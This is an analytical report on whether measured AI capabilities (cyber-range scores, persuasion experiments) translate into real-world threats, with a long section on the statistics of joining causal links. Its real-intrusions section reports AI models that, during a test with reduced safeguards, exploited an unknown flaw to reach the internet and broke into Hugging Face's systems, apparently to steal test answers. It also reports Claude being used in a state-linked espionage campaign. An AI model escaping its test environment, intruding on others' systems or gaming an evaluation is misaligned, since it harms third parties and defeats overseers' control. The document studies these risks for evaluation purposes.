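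With newer models, results on single tasks can instead lead testers to overestimate success in whole attacks. AISI has six single tasks that would take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under a tight limit on how much text it could process, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. But it finished The Last Ones, a 20-hour attack, only three times in ten.

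Scores this high also make single tasks less useful for tracking progress. AISI estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Without the limit on text, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length. It needs longer and harder tasks to find where the models start to fail.

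A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much a nearly perfect score can hide. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI hacking skills, tested both models in cooperation with OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these average success rates.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
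| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Whole multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

On network attacks, the older model was only six points below the maximum score, yet the newer one was more than twice as likely to complete a whole scenario. This is unsurprising because small gains at each step compound over a chain. In a scenario with 21 equally hard steps, raising the success rate per step from 94% to 97.5% would raise the completion rate from 27% to 59%.

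But the single-task scores can't explain why GPT-6 Astra still failed 41% of the time, because it scored perfectly on two of the three kinds of task. One possible reason is that the scenarios require planning and recovery from mistakes, which short tasks barely test. Another is that the model struggles wherever a scenario requires evasion, the one skill that hardly improved. Irregular also set 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and the older model solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group.

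Results also depend on the software around a model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consulting firm tried to get 18 models to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness, a program that organises a model's work and gives it tools, then closed the gap. A better harness may therefore make a ranking of models out of date, even if nobody releases a new model.

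### The hardened range

AISI planted weaknesses in The Last Ones for models to find. It then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted route. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model's goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

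AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The head of AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes, but after 12 successes in 12 runs, a true success rate below about 74% would be surprising.

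The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. Besides applying known methods, the models formed hypotheses about how the systems worked, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about difficult targets than anything from The Last Ones. In June 2026, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) had still found that leading models were far from reliable at complete attacks and that their results varied a lot between runs.

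Zero Energy did not test every link. AISI had planned for the models to break in from outside, but a mistake in the network's setup let them reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines. They still had plenty to do because they had no passwords, but the result does not cleanly measure how often they could break in from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one inside.

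The network had automated security software, but no person or AI investigated alarms or shut the attacker out. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI had also turned off some built-in Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A larger network could be harder to search, but it would also offer more ways in.

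Without defenders, a slow attack is as good as a fast one. Suppose a security team had a 10% chance each hour of detecting and stopping the attack. A 15.4-hour run would finish undetected about 20% of the time, but GPT-6 Astra's typical run of 42.6 hours would do so only about 1% of the time. Two models with perfect scores on the undefended range could therefore have very different success rates on a defended one. The National Cyber Security Centre judged in March 2026 that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, though that was before any of these models came out.

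AISI also disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse for these tests. This is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, and the results are relevant to an attacker who steals a model or gets around its safeguards. They do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. However, better tools, a larger budget or a skilled human partner could improve on these results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

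### Real intrusions

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to start exploiting a weakness and which data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

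The campaign came about seven months before any model finished The Last Ones alone. The range results were accurate, but these attackers did not need an AI that could complete an attack alone. People could take over at the points where the AI was most likely to fail. It often made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. The attackers could also try many targets. An attack that works one time in ten has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once against 30 independent targets. If models usually fail on a range, that is therefore only weak reassurance about what a supervised model can do across many targets.

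Other tests had anticipated the campaign only in part. Anthropic's evaluations had shown cyber capability doubling in six months, and the company expected attackers to use it, but was still struck by how quickly they did so on a large scale. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues had predicted earlier in 2025 that AI would mainly give attackers more speed and scale, which fits a campaign that relied on standard tools. But they had also judged that the model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, could not significantly assist high-impact attacks. That may have been true of that model, but within months it was a poor guide to what the best models could do.

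In July 2026, OpenAI's models carried out an intrusion without human direction while the company was testing their hacking skills in an isolated environment, with safeguards reduced for the test. OpenAI (2026) found that the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the test answers.

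Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack involving thousands of separate actions over a weekend. The company's investigators analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. The intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, the digital keys to a system. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had altered any public models or datasets. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the attack, and its staff contained it.

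This incident covered links that AISI's ranges had left out. The models had to get out of one network and into another, which belonged to a company with working defences. OpenAI concludes that the abilities AISI had measured apply in real settings. This seems right for breaking into a network and moving through it, because a single success shows that such an attack is possible, though not how often it would work.

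GPT-5.6 Sol, which later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, took part in the incident, but OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to a more capable research model that the company never intended to release. Public test results for Sol would have been a poor guide to what the models could do together. The incident is also only indirect evidence of what criminals could do, because they do not normally have access to unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

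Nobody can calculate a real-world success rate to compare with AISI's three in ten or 12 out of 12. Incidents become known when someone detects, investigates and discloses them, so the record omits unnoticed intrusions and most failed attempts. An AI company also sees only the misuse of its own models. Little is known about what other options the known attackers had, so we cannot tell from the 2025 campaign how many of the same organisations a skilled team would have broken into without AI.

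Even less evidence supports the link from access to serious damage. Both intrusions exposed data, but neither disrupted a vital service or did major harm to an economy. Hugging Face stopped the intruder only after it had spread to several internal systems, and a slower response might have allowed much more harm. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time, which would at least show how often an AI attacker reaches its goal before defenders shut it out.

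## Does AI persuasion measured in experiments carry through to elections?

For AI persuasion to change an election result, voters must see an AI message, pay attention to it, and change their opinions lastingly, and enough of them must then change their votes. Experiments on tens of thousands of people show that AI chatbots reliably change opinions. The other links in this chain are much less well tested, and most of the evidence on them suggests that the effect on an election would be far smaller than the effect in an experiment.

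### Changing opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

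Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models just told to be persuasive, but their claims also tended to be less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point.

Opinions of famous politicians are harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises the American one. More than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and their preferences moved by only 2 or 3 points out of 100. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was at least 10 points, perhaps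 because fewer people had made up their minds.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The equivalent gaps in Canada and Poland were between 6 and 10 points. These gaps are between people who talked to chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so the effect of one chatbot compared with no conversation would be smaller.

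More recent models can be more persuasive than very skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid them to research the issues and offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

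### How long the change lasts

Opinions drift back after the conversation, and several of these experiments measured by how much.

| Study | Outcome | Time since the conversation | Share of AI's effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Views on policy | One month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Support for an immigration policy | Five weeks | About 38% (from 13 points to 5) |
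| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Preference between US presidential candidates | More than a month | 26%, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Views on policy | Five to ten months | About one seventh (from 12.9 points to 1.9) |

Lin and colleagues' headline figure is higher, at slightly more than a third. To get it, they tested whether the people who had changed most just after the conversation were also the furthest from their original view a month later. This method can detect small lasting changes, but some people may have changed their minds for reasons other than the chatbot's arguments. The 26% in the table comes from comparing the groups randomly assigned to the two chatbots. That comparison is more reliable evidence that the chatbots caused the change, but it is too imprecise to rule out that the effect had disappeared. For stated votes, the same comparison still showed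 a 3-point effect for Harris a month later, but none for Trump.

The 1.9 points that remained after five to ten months (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) are clearer evidence of a lasting effect. They also make it less likely that participants had merely said what the researchers wanted to hear. But a campaign that wanted most of the immediate effect would have to reach voters shortly before the election, when other campaigns are also competing for their attention and advertising costs more.

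### From opinions to actions

None of these experiments measured how people actually voted. The closest evidence is on other political acts. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave 14,779 people in the UK the chance to sign a real petition, which required their name and email address. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

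These effects are large, but they did not follow from the changes in opinion. Factual arguments about the issue were among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already had. An analyst therefore can't assume that a fixed share of the people who change their minds will act. The researchers also found no correlation between a chatbot's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. That finding is less secure because they compared only 15 versions of the chatbot in one experiment and eight in the other, and could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

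Signing a petition straight after a conversation is also much easier than voting differently months later. In the comparison with professional canvassers, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

### What it costs to get a voter's attention

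Researchers paid the participants in all these experiments, so the results are little help in estimating how many people would choose to talk to a political chatbot. Chen and colleagues tried to find out by advertising one on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 on advertising and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each, plus about 5 cents each for computing. In their earlier experiment, the chatbot had raised support for the policy by about 5 percentage points after five weeks. If it did equally well with people who clicked on the advertisement, each persuaded voter would cost $3.68 / 0.05 = $74. Offering people $1 to talk reduced this estimate to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, reduced it to $48.

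Chen and colleagues put the cost with conventional video advertising at $100. A video had also produced a lasting effect of about 5 points in their experiment, and showing an advertisement on YouTube costs around 5 cents a view. But people waiting for a YouTube video to start pay less attention than people in a paid study, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the experimental effect would remain in real life. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The $100 figure uses the 1% estimate.

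| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Cost per voter persuaded by advertising |
|---|---|
| 1% | $0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100 |
| 2% | $50 |
| 14% | $7 |
| 60% | $1.70 |

The chatbot is cheaper only if advertisements lose at least about 98% of their effect. Chen and colleagues had reasons to be pessimistic, since real campaigns often achieve very little and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But they assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect. If it also kept only 14%, its cost would rise from $74 to about $530. Someone typing replies is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for an advertisement to end, so the chatbot's effect may need a smaller discount, but it still needs one because people from Prolific engaged more willingly than people from Meta.

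Newer models are more persuasive, but doubling the chatbot's effect would only halve its cost, to $37. That is still about five times the $7 cost of advertising at the experts' median estimate.

Reach is an even bigger problem than cost. Of the roughly 8,250 people who saw the advertisement that offered $1, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If a campaign showed this advertisement to every voter in a state with a million voters, it would get about 8,800 conversations and change about 440 minds. If all 440 people switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 880 votes, or less than 0.1 percentage points. A chatbot twice as persuasive would move it by less than 0.2 points. We can infer little about elections from the effect on opinions, even if it is strong and well replicated, while so few people start a conversation and nobody has measured how those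 who do will vote.

### Results from ordinary campaigns

Political scientists have measured how older methods such as canvassing and advertising affect votes, or at least voters' choices during real campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments and found an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They then ran nine more experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average effect was again zero. Vargiu and Nai put a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect at less than one percentage point, so advertising may still have small effects that matter in close races.

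These field experiments give good reason to doubt that AI's effects will carry over to elections, although they did not test AI. Professional canvassers moved opinions on policy by 6.9 points in the 2026 experiment, and AI moved them almost twice as much. If canvassing has almost no effect on votes in a general election, a method that moves opinions twice as much may not have much effect either.

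Several things could explain why effects shrink so much outside experiments. Study participants have agreed to concentrate on one message, whereas voters can ignore it. Voters also hear the other side, often many times, and have weeks or months to forget the message. In a presidential race, most of them already know a lot about the candidates, which fits the small effect Lin and colleagues found in the United States.

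According to a summary by PoliSciData, campaigns did persuade voters in exceptional cases, when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding people open to persuasion. Contact long before an election also had an effect if researchers measured it immediately, but the effect tended to fade. In a brief on the research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the organisation Working America used early experiments to identify persuadable voters. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing whom to contact based on polls, past experience and intuition. AI could make such experiments much cheaper, so successes like this may become more common.

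### Could AI make attention cheap?

People already talk to chatbots, which is the best reason to expect larger effects in future. Nearly all of the $3.68 per conversation was spent on getting someone to start. With an assistant the voter already used, a conversation would cost only the 5 cents of computing, or $1 per persuaded voter if the effect stayed the same. In their comparison of AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, including to discuss politics, and that these conversations can shift their views.

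A campaign can't simply take over someone's assistant, but the company that runs the assistant can decide which positions it will argue for. This is a different threat from a campaign buying better persuasion, and the experiments on opinions are more relevant to it because the voter has already chosen to have the conversation. But rival companies or campaigns might respond, and users might leave an assistant they thought was biased.

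Constant use could also make AI more persuasive. Chen and colleagues expect people to trust chatbots more as they form relationships with them. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and the effects added up, ten conversations would move a person 19 points. If later conversations only repeated arguments the person had already accepted, the total might stay close to 1.9 points. The 2026 follow-up can't distinguish between these possibilities, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

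Campaigns already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and some now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Voters then don't have to seek out a chatbot, but few are likely to spend 14 minutes reading 300-word replies, as the typical participant did when AI beat the debaters. With short, slow messages, AI was about as persuasive as a well-prepared human. It would still be far cheaper than hiring one, so AI may increase the number of political conversations more than how persuasive each one is.

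Once people are talking to a chatbot, knowing that it is an AI may not make them harder to persuade. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was just as persuasive when it identified itself as an AI as when it claimed to be human. Whether people would reply to an AI at all is a separate question. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes an experiment that asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them about an issue on which they disagreed with the campaign. This design can measure how people feel about being contacted, but not how many would reply to a real message.

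A campaign that already uses AI to text voters could test whether this changes election results by randomly choosing the districts where it uses AI and comparing the official results. It would need many districts to detect an effect of a fraction of a percentage point. But this would test the whole chain from text message to election result, including the effect of people deleting the message without reading it.

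## When can separately measured effects be joined into one?

Few threat chains allow such a complete test. Researchers usually have one experiment on an early step and another, with different participants, on a later one. Multiplying the two effects, the obvious way to combine them, is correct only under some conditions. Otherwise, the effect of the whole chain can be zero or many times the product, even if both experiments were perfect.

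### The joining formula

Let X be access to AI, M the intermediate result and Y the later outcome. Statisticians write "do X" when someone sets X from outside, for example by assigning AI at random, instead of observing who chooses to use it. If one experiment measures how X changes M and another measures how M changes Y, the formula for joining them is

P(Y | do X) = Σₘ P(m | do X) × P(Y | do m)

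where Σₘ means adding up over every value m that the intermediate result can take.

Suppose AI raises an intruder's chance of getting an administrator's password from 20% to 40%, and intruders who fail still have an ordinary user's password. In a separate experiment where testers hand out passwords at random, intruders steal the target files 50% of the time with an administrator's password and 10% of the time with an ordinary one. The formula predicts theft in 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26% of attempts with AI, and in 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18% without it. The difference, 8 percentage points, is the product of the two effects (0.2 × 0.4).

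This is right only if AI's whole effect comes through the password. Suppose AI also helps intruders search the network, so they find the files 70% of the time with an administrator's password and 20% with an ordinary one. With AI they would then succeed in 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40% of attempts, and the real effect would be 22 points. Researchers can avoid this error by varying access to AI in the later experiment too. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes such a pair of randomised studies, in which one sets both the treatment and the intermediate result and the other sets only the treatment. Varying access to AI in both experiments usually makes sense for threat chains, because an attacker who has AI for one step will probably have it for the next.

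The formula also requires that no shared factor affects both how X changes M and how M changes Y. *Do-search* (2020), which presents a tool for checking whether a set of studies can answer a causal question, shows that only some hidden factors cause trouble. For example, enthusiastic people may be more likely to use AI and also work harder at the first step, but this is harmless because randomly assigning AI breaks the connection between enthusiasm and AI use. If a hidden factor such as skill affects both the intermediate result and the later outcome, however, the two experiments cannot be joined, and researchers would need an experiment that assigns X and measures Y.

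Handing out passwords at random gives a correct estimate of how much a password helps the average participant. It doesn't solve this problem, though, because the people who obtain a password in a real attack may be unusually good or bad at using it.

The formula is closely related to the front-door criterion, which Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced in 1995 for estimating an effect without experiments. The usual example is smoking. Some hidden trait might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer, so a simple comparison of smokers with non-smokers could mislead. But if smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the trait affects tar only through smoking, researchers can estimate the two links separately and join them:

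P(y | do x) = Σₘ P(m | x) × Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) × P(x′)

The inner sum estimates the effect of tar by comparing people with different amounts of it, separately among smokers and non-smokers, and then averaging. This requires both smokers and non-smokers at every level of tar, and no other factor that affects both tar and cancer. According to *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024), researchers have rarely applied the criterion, possibly because its requirements are demanding. Experiments remove the worry that people who choose AI differ from those who don't, but M must still carry the whole effect, and a shared factor such as skill is still a problem.

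### When AI helps people who can't use the help

Suppose half of a population are experts, who can complete two steps without AI. The other half are novices, who need AI to complete step one and can't complete step two even if given a finished step one.

An experiment on step one would show that AI raises the completion rate from 50% to 100%, an effect of 0.5. An experiment on step two would show that starting with a finished step one raises the completion rate from zero to 50%, also an effect of 0.5. The product is 0.25, but the true effect of AI on the final outcome is zero, because the experts would have succeeded anyway and the novices still fail.

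Now suppose that half of the population need AI to complete step one but can then complete step two, while the other half can't complete either step. The two experiments would measure the same effects as before, but AI would now raise the final success rate from zero to 50%.

| | Effect at step one | Effect at step two | Product | True effect of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different halves respond at each step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
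| The same half responds at both steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Glynn (2012), in *The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects*, uses a similar example with two types of country and calls the mistake the product fallacy. If a is the effect at step one for a particular person and b is the effect at step two for the same person, then

average of (a × b) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

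The covariance measures whether people with a large effect at one step also tend to have a large effect at the other. It is −0.25 in the first row of the table and +0.25 in the second, which accounts for the whole error.

AI can change a chain's final success rate even if its average effect at one link is zero. For example, AI might enable half of a population to complete step one and mislead the other half, who would have succeeded alone, into failing. Its average effect on step one would be zero, but if only the people it helps can complete step two, it would raise the final success rate by 50 percentage points.

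Researchers cannot measure the covariance directly, because they see each person attempt step one either with AI or without it, but not both. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026) explains that this problem generally remains even when a single experiment measures both the intermediate and the final outcome.

The two averages still limit the chain's effect if AI never makes step one harder for anyone, completing step one never makes step two harder, and AI works only through step one. The chain's effect then can't be larger than the smaller of the two link effects. It also can't be smaller than their sum minus 1, or smaller than zero if that result is negative.

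| Effect at each of two links | Product | Possible effect of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 to 0.9 |

Multiplying is therefore fairly safe when both links are very strong. When both are weak, the true effect could be ten times the product or nothing at all. Most effects that researchers have measured in threat chains are closer to the top of this table than the bottom.

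If an intermediate result can backfire, even the direction of the chain's effect is uncertain. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, constructed a hypothetical population in which both links have an average effect of +0.2 but the chain has an effect of −0.2. This could happen in a political campaign. Suppose a message makes 30% of voters more interested in a candidate, and the interest turns them against the candidate. Another 10% become less interested, which keeps them from turning against the candidate. The remaining 60% would support the candidate if they became interested, but the message does not change their interest. On average the message raises interest and interest raises support, yet the candidate loses votes because of the message. This is less of a concern in a laboratory, where finishing one step rarely makes the next one harder.

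A partial solution is to measure each link separately for different groups. In the first example, novices have an effect of 1 at step one and 0 at step two, while experts have 0 at step one and 1 at step two. Multiplying within each group correctly gives zero for both. To combine the groups, researchers also need to know their sizes, and *Do-search* shows that two experiments plus a survey of those sizes can be enough. For a threat chain, however, the relevant population is people who would attempt an attack, and no survey can count them.

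Grouping can change the answer with real data. Glynn re-examined a study arguing that countries with an Islamic religious tradition were less democratic partly because of the subordination of women, which the study measured by the ratio of men to women. Splitting the countries by income left the average effect at each link fairly similar but substantially changed the estimate for the chain. Unmeasured differences within each income group could still bias the new estimate.

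All these calculations assume that the same person carries out both steps, but criminals can divide the work. Suppose there are 100 novices and 100 experts in the first example. Without AI, the experts complete step one 100 times and then step two 100 times. With AI, the novices also complete step one 100 times, but they cannot use the results. If they can sell these results to the experts, and each expert has time to complete step two twice, final successes double to 200. So AI that has no effect on the success of people working alone may have a large effect on that of a group or a black market.

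### Success rates over five steps

Multiplying average success rates can make a chain look harder than it is, as the 2025 laboratory trial showed, and the error can grow with the number of steps. Suppose half of all attackers succeed 90% of the time at each of five steps, and the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The true rate for the whole chain is (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵)/2, or about 30%.

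The product is wrong because the weaker attackers drop out early. After step one, nine in ten of the remaining attackers are skilled, so the success rate at step two is 82%. It is about 90% at each of the last three steps.

The effect of AI on the whole chain also depends on whom it helps.

| | Average success at each step | Product of the averages | True completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 3% | 30% |
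| AI raises the weaker half from 10% to 50% | 70% | 17% | 31% |
| AI raises the stronger half from 90% to 99% | 54.5% | 5% | 48% |

Helping the weaker attackers looks much more dangerous in tests of single steps, because it raises the average success rate by 20 points, compared with 4.5 points for helping the stronger attackers. But it hardly changes the number who finish, since an attacker with a 50% chance at each of five steps has only about a 3% chance of completing them all. Helping the stronger attackers adds 18 points to the completion rate. If a trial reported only the average uplift at each step, readers would therefore rank the two cases in the wrong order.

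Multiplying average success rates can also make a chain look easier than it is. Suppose half of the attackers succeed 90% of the time at computer work and 10% at laboratory work, and the other half have the reverse rates. The average success rate is then 50% for each step. The product is 25%, but only 9% of attackers working alone would complete both steps.

### Causes that don't carry along a chain

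Philosophers have studied a more basic version of this question, whether causation is transitive. If A causes B and B causes C, must A cause C? Hitchcock (2001) argues in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* that it need not. In one example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks just in time. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but it would be absurd to conclude that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

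Both links are real, but the conclusion fails because the boulder also created the danger that made ducking useful. In terms of the formula, only part of the boulder's effect passes through ducking.

Some philosophers define a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect. Causation in this sense can also fail to carry along a chain, so A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. In *Probabilistic causality and the question of transitivity*, Eells and Sober (1983) proved that it does carry along the chain under a condition called screening off, which means that once we know whether B happened, knowing about A tells us nothing more about C. The same condition is enough for evidence, so if A makes B more likely and B makes C more likely, screening off ensures that A makes C more likely.

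The population of novices and experts fails this condition. Without AI, only experts complete step one, and all of them complete step two, but with AI, half of those who complete step one are novices, so only half complete step two. Knowing that someone completed step one is therefore not enough to predict whether they will complete step two, because it also matters whether they needed AI for step one.

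Researchers can check whether AI helps weaker candidates pass step one whenever the same participants attempt both steps. If people who passed step one with AI do worse at step two than people who passed without it, AI is probably having this effect. If those who passed do equally well in both groups, and those who failed also do equally well in both groups, the observed rates can safely be joined for that population. But a small trial could easily miss a difference because few people may reach step two.

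### Does the next test start where the last one stopped?

The formula uses M both for what the earlier experiment measures and for what the later experiment sets. *Establishing a Causal Chain* (Spencer, Zanna and Fong, 2005) explicitly requires these to be the same variable. It illustrates this with a 1974 study by Word, Zanna and Cooper of how stereotypes can fulfil themselves. In the first experiment, white participants interviewed Black and white applicants and behaved more distantly towards the Black ones. In the second, trained white interviewers treated white applicants the way either the Black or the white applicants had been treated in the first, and those treated more distantly performed worse.

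The researchers had to show that the interviewers in the second experiment were reproducing the behaviour recorded in the first. Even then, the second experiment measured how white applicants respond to distant treatment. Applying the result to Black applicants also requires assuming that they respond similarly.

Tests of AI threat chains match much less closely, because different teams usually designed them for different purposes.

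| Chain | What an earlier test measures | What the later step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | How quickly a developer finishes a task | Finished experiments that teach researchers something |
| Biological misuse | Correct answers to problems on a computer | Advice that a beginner can follow in a laboratory |
| Cyberattack | Solved security puzzles | Access to the particular network an attacker wants |
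| Political persuasion | A rating given just after a conversation | An opinion that lasts until election day |

A mismatch like this leaves an untested step between the two tests. That step may be easy, but the two tests can't establish whether it is.

The participants should also match across experiments. Those in a second experiment may be more skilled, better paid or more motivated than the people who got through the first. *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability* (2018) shows that using an earlier experiment on an intermediate outcome is mathematically similar to applying a result from one population to another. In both cases, researchers have to say which differences matter and have data on them, so describing both samples as "novices" is not enough.

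Timing can cause a mismatch between the two steps. The intermediate result may fade before the next step uses it, as opinions do. The two tests may also use different generations of AI. If a 2025 model produced the result for step one and a 2026 model produced the result for step two, multiplying the two effects does not measure what either model can do.

Scale matters because most experiments give AI to a few people while everything around them stays the same. Imai and colleagues state the usual assumption that treating one person does not affect anyone else's outcome. This is reasonable for 20 developers spread across 20 companies. But if everyone in one company gets faster at once, they compete for the same computing power and code reviewers. Effects can also be larger at scale, for instance if people share the methods that worked.

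### Opponents who respond

Attackers and political campaigns face opponents who react, which can make a joined estimate wrong. Suppose AI doubles the number of software flaws that an attacker finds in a year, from 20 to 40, and that one in ten of these flaws leads to a break-in. Joining the two results predicts a rise from two break-ins a year to four. But if the defenders use the same AI to find and repair half of the flaws first, there will still be two break-ins a year.

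As in the boulder example, AI creates a danger and also prompts the response that averts it. Both link tests could be accurate, but the one-in-ten rate was measured before the defenders had AI, so it would be a mistake to use it to predict what happens once they have it.

A response can also come too late or fail. If defenders do block one route, attackers can switch to another that the researchers never tested. Unlike randomly chosen volunteers, attackers also choose where to use AI. A skilled group with one weak point will use AI there, so the people who get help at a step will often be those most able to use the result. That makes the covariance positive and the simple product too low.

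To account for such reactions, researchers would have to measure the later link while opponents are responding, as the AI Security Institute plans to do in its cyber ranges. The result would still apply only to those defenders, with the tools and habits they had at the time.

### Chains of experiments and their critics

Spencer and colleagues defended testing links separately. By 2005, psychologists had come to prefer a statistical method called mediation analysis. Researchers using this method randomise only the original cause, measure both the intermediate result and the outcome, and use regression to estimate how much of the effect passed through the intermediate result. Spencer and colleagues objected that such a study provides only correlational evidence for the second link. They argued that two experiments are usually better when researchers can easily measure and change the intermediate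 result.

Imai and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which threatening news stories about immigrants increased both anxiety and opposition to immigration. Their analysis suggested that anxiety carried part of the effect. That inference could be wrong, because fearful people might be both more anxious and more opposed to immigration. Imai and colleagues found that the conclusion held as long as such a trait explained less than about 26% of the variation in both anxiety and opinion. This calculation, called a sensitivity analysis, cannot show whether the trait exists, but it shows how much readers must assume to accept the conclusion.

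Testing each link in its own experiment avoids that weakness, but Spencer and colleagues concede that this approach does not easily show how much of the total effect passes through the intermediate result. They say that many researchers care more about establishing causation. Imai and colleagues reply by pointing to the population in which both links are positive but the chain is negative. The example of novices and experts is even more relevant to AI risk, because both experiments give a clear positive result although the chain works for no one.

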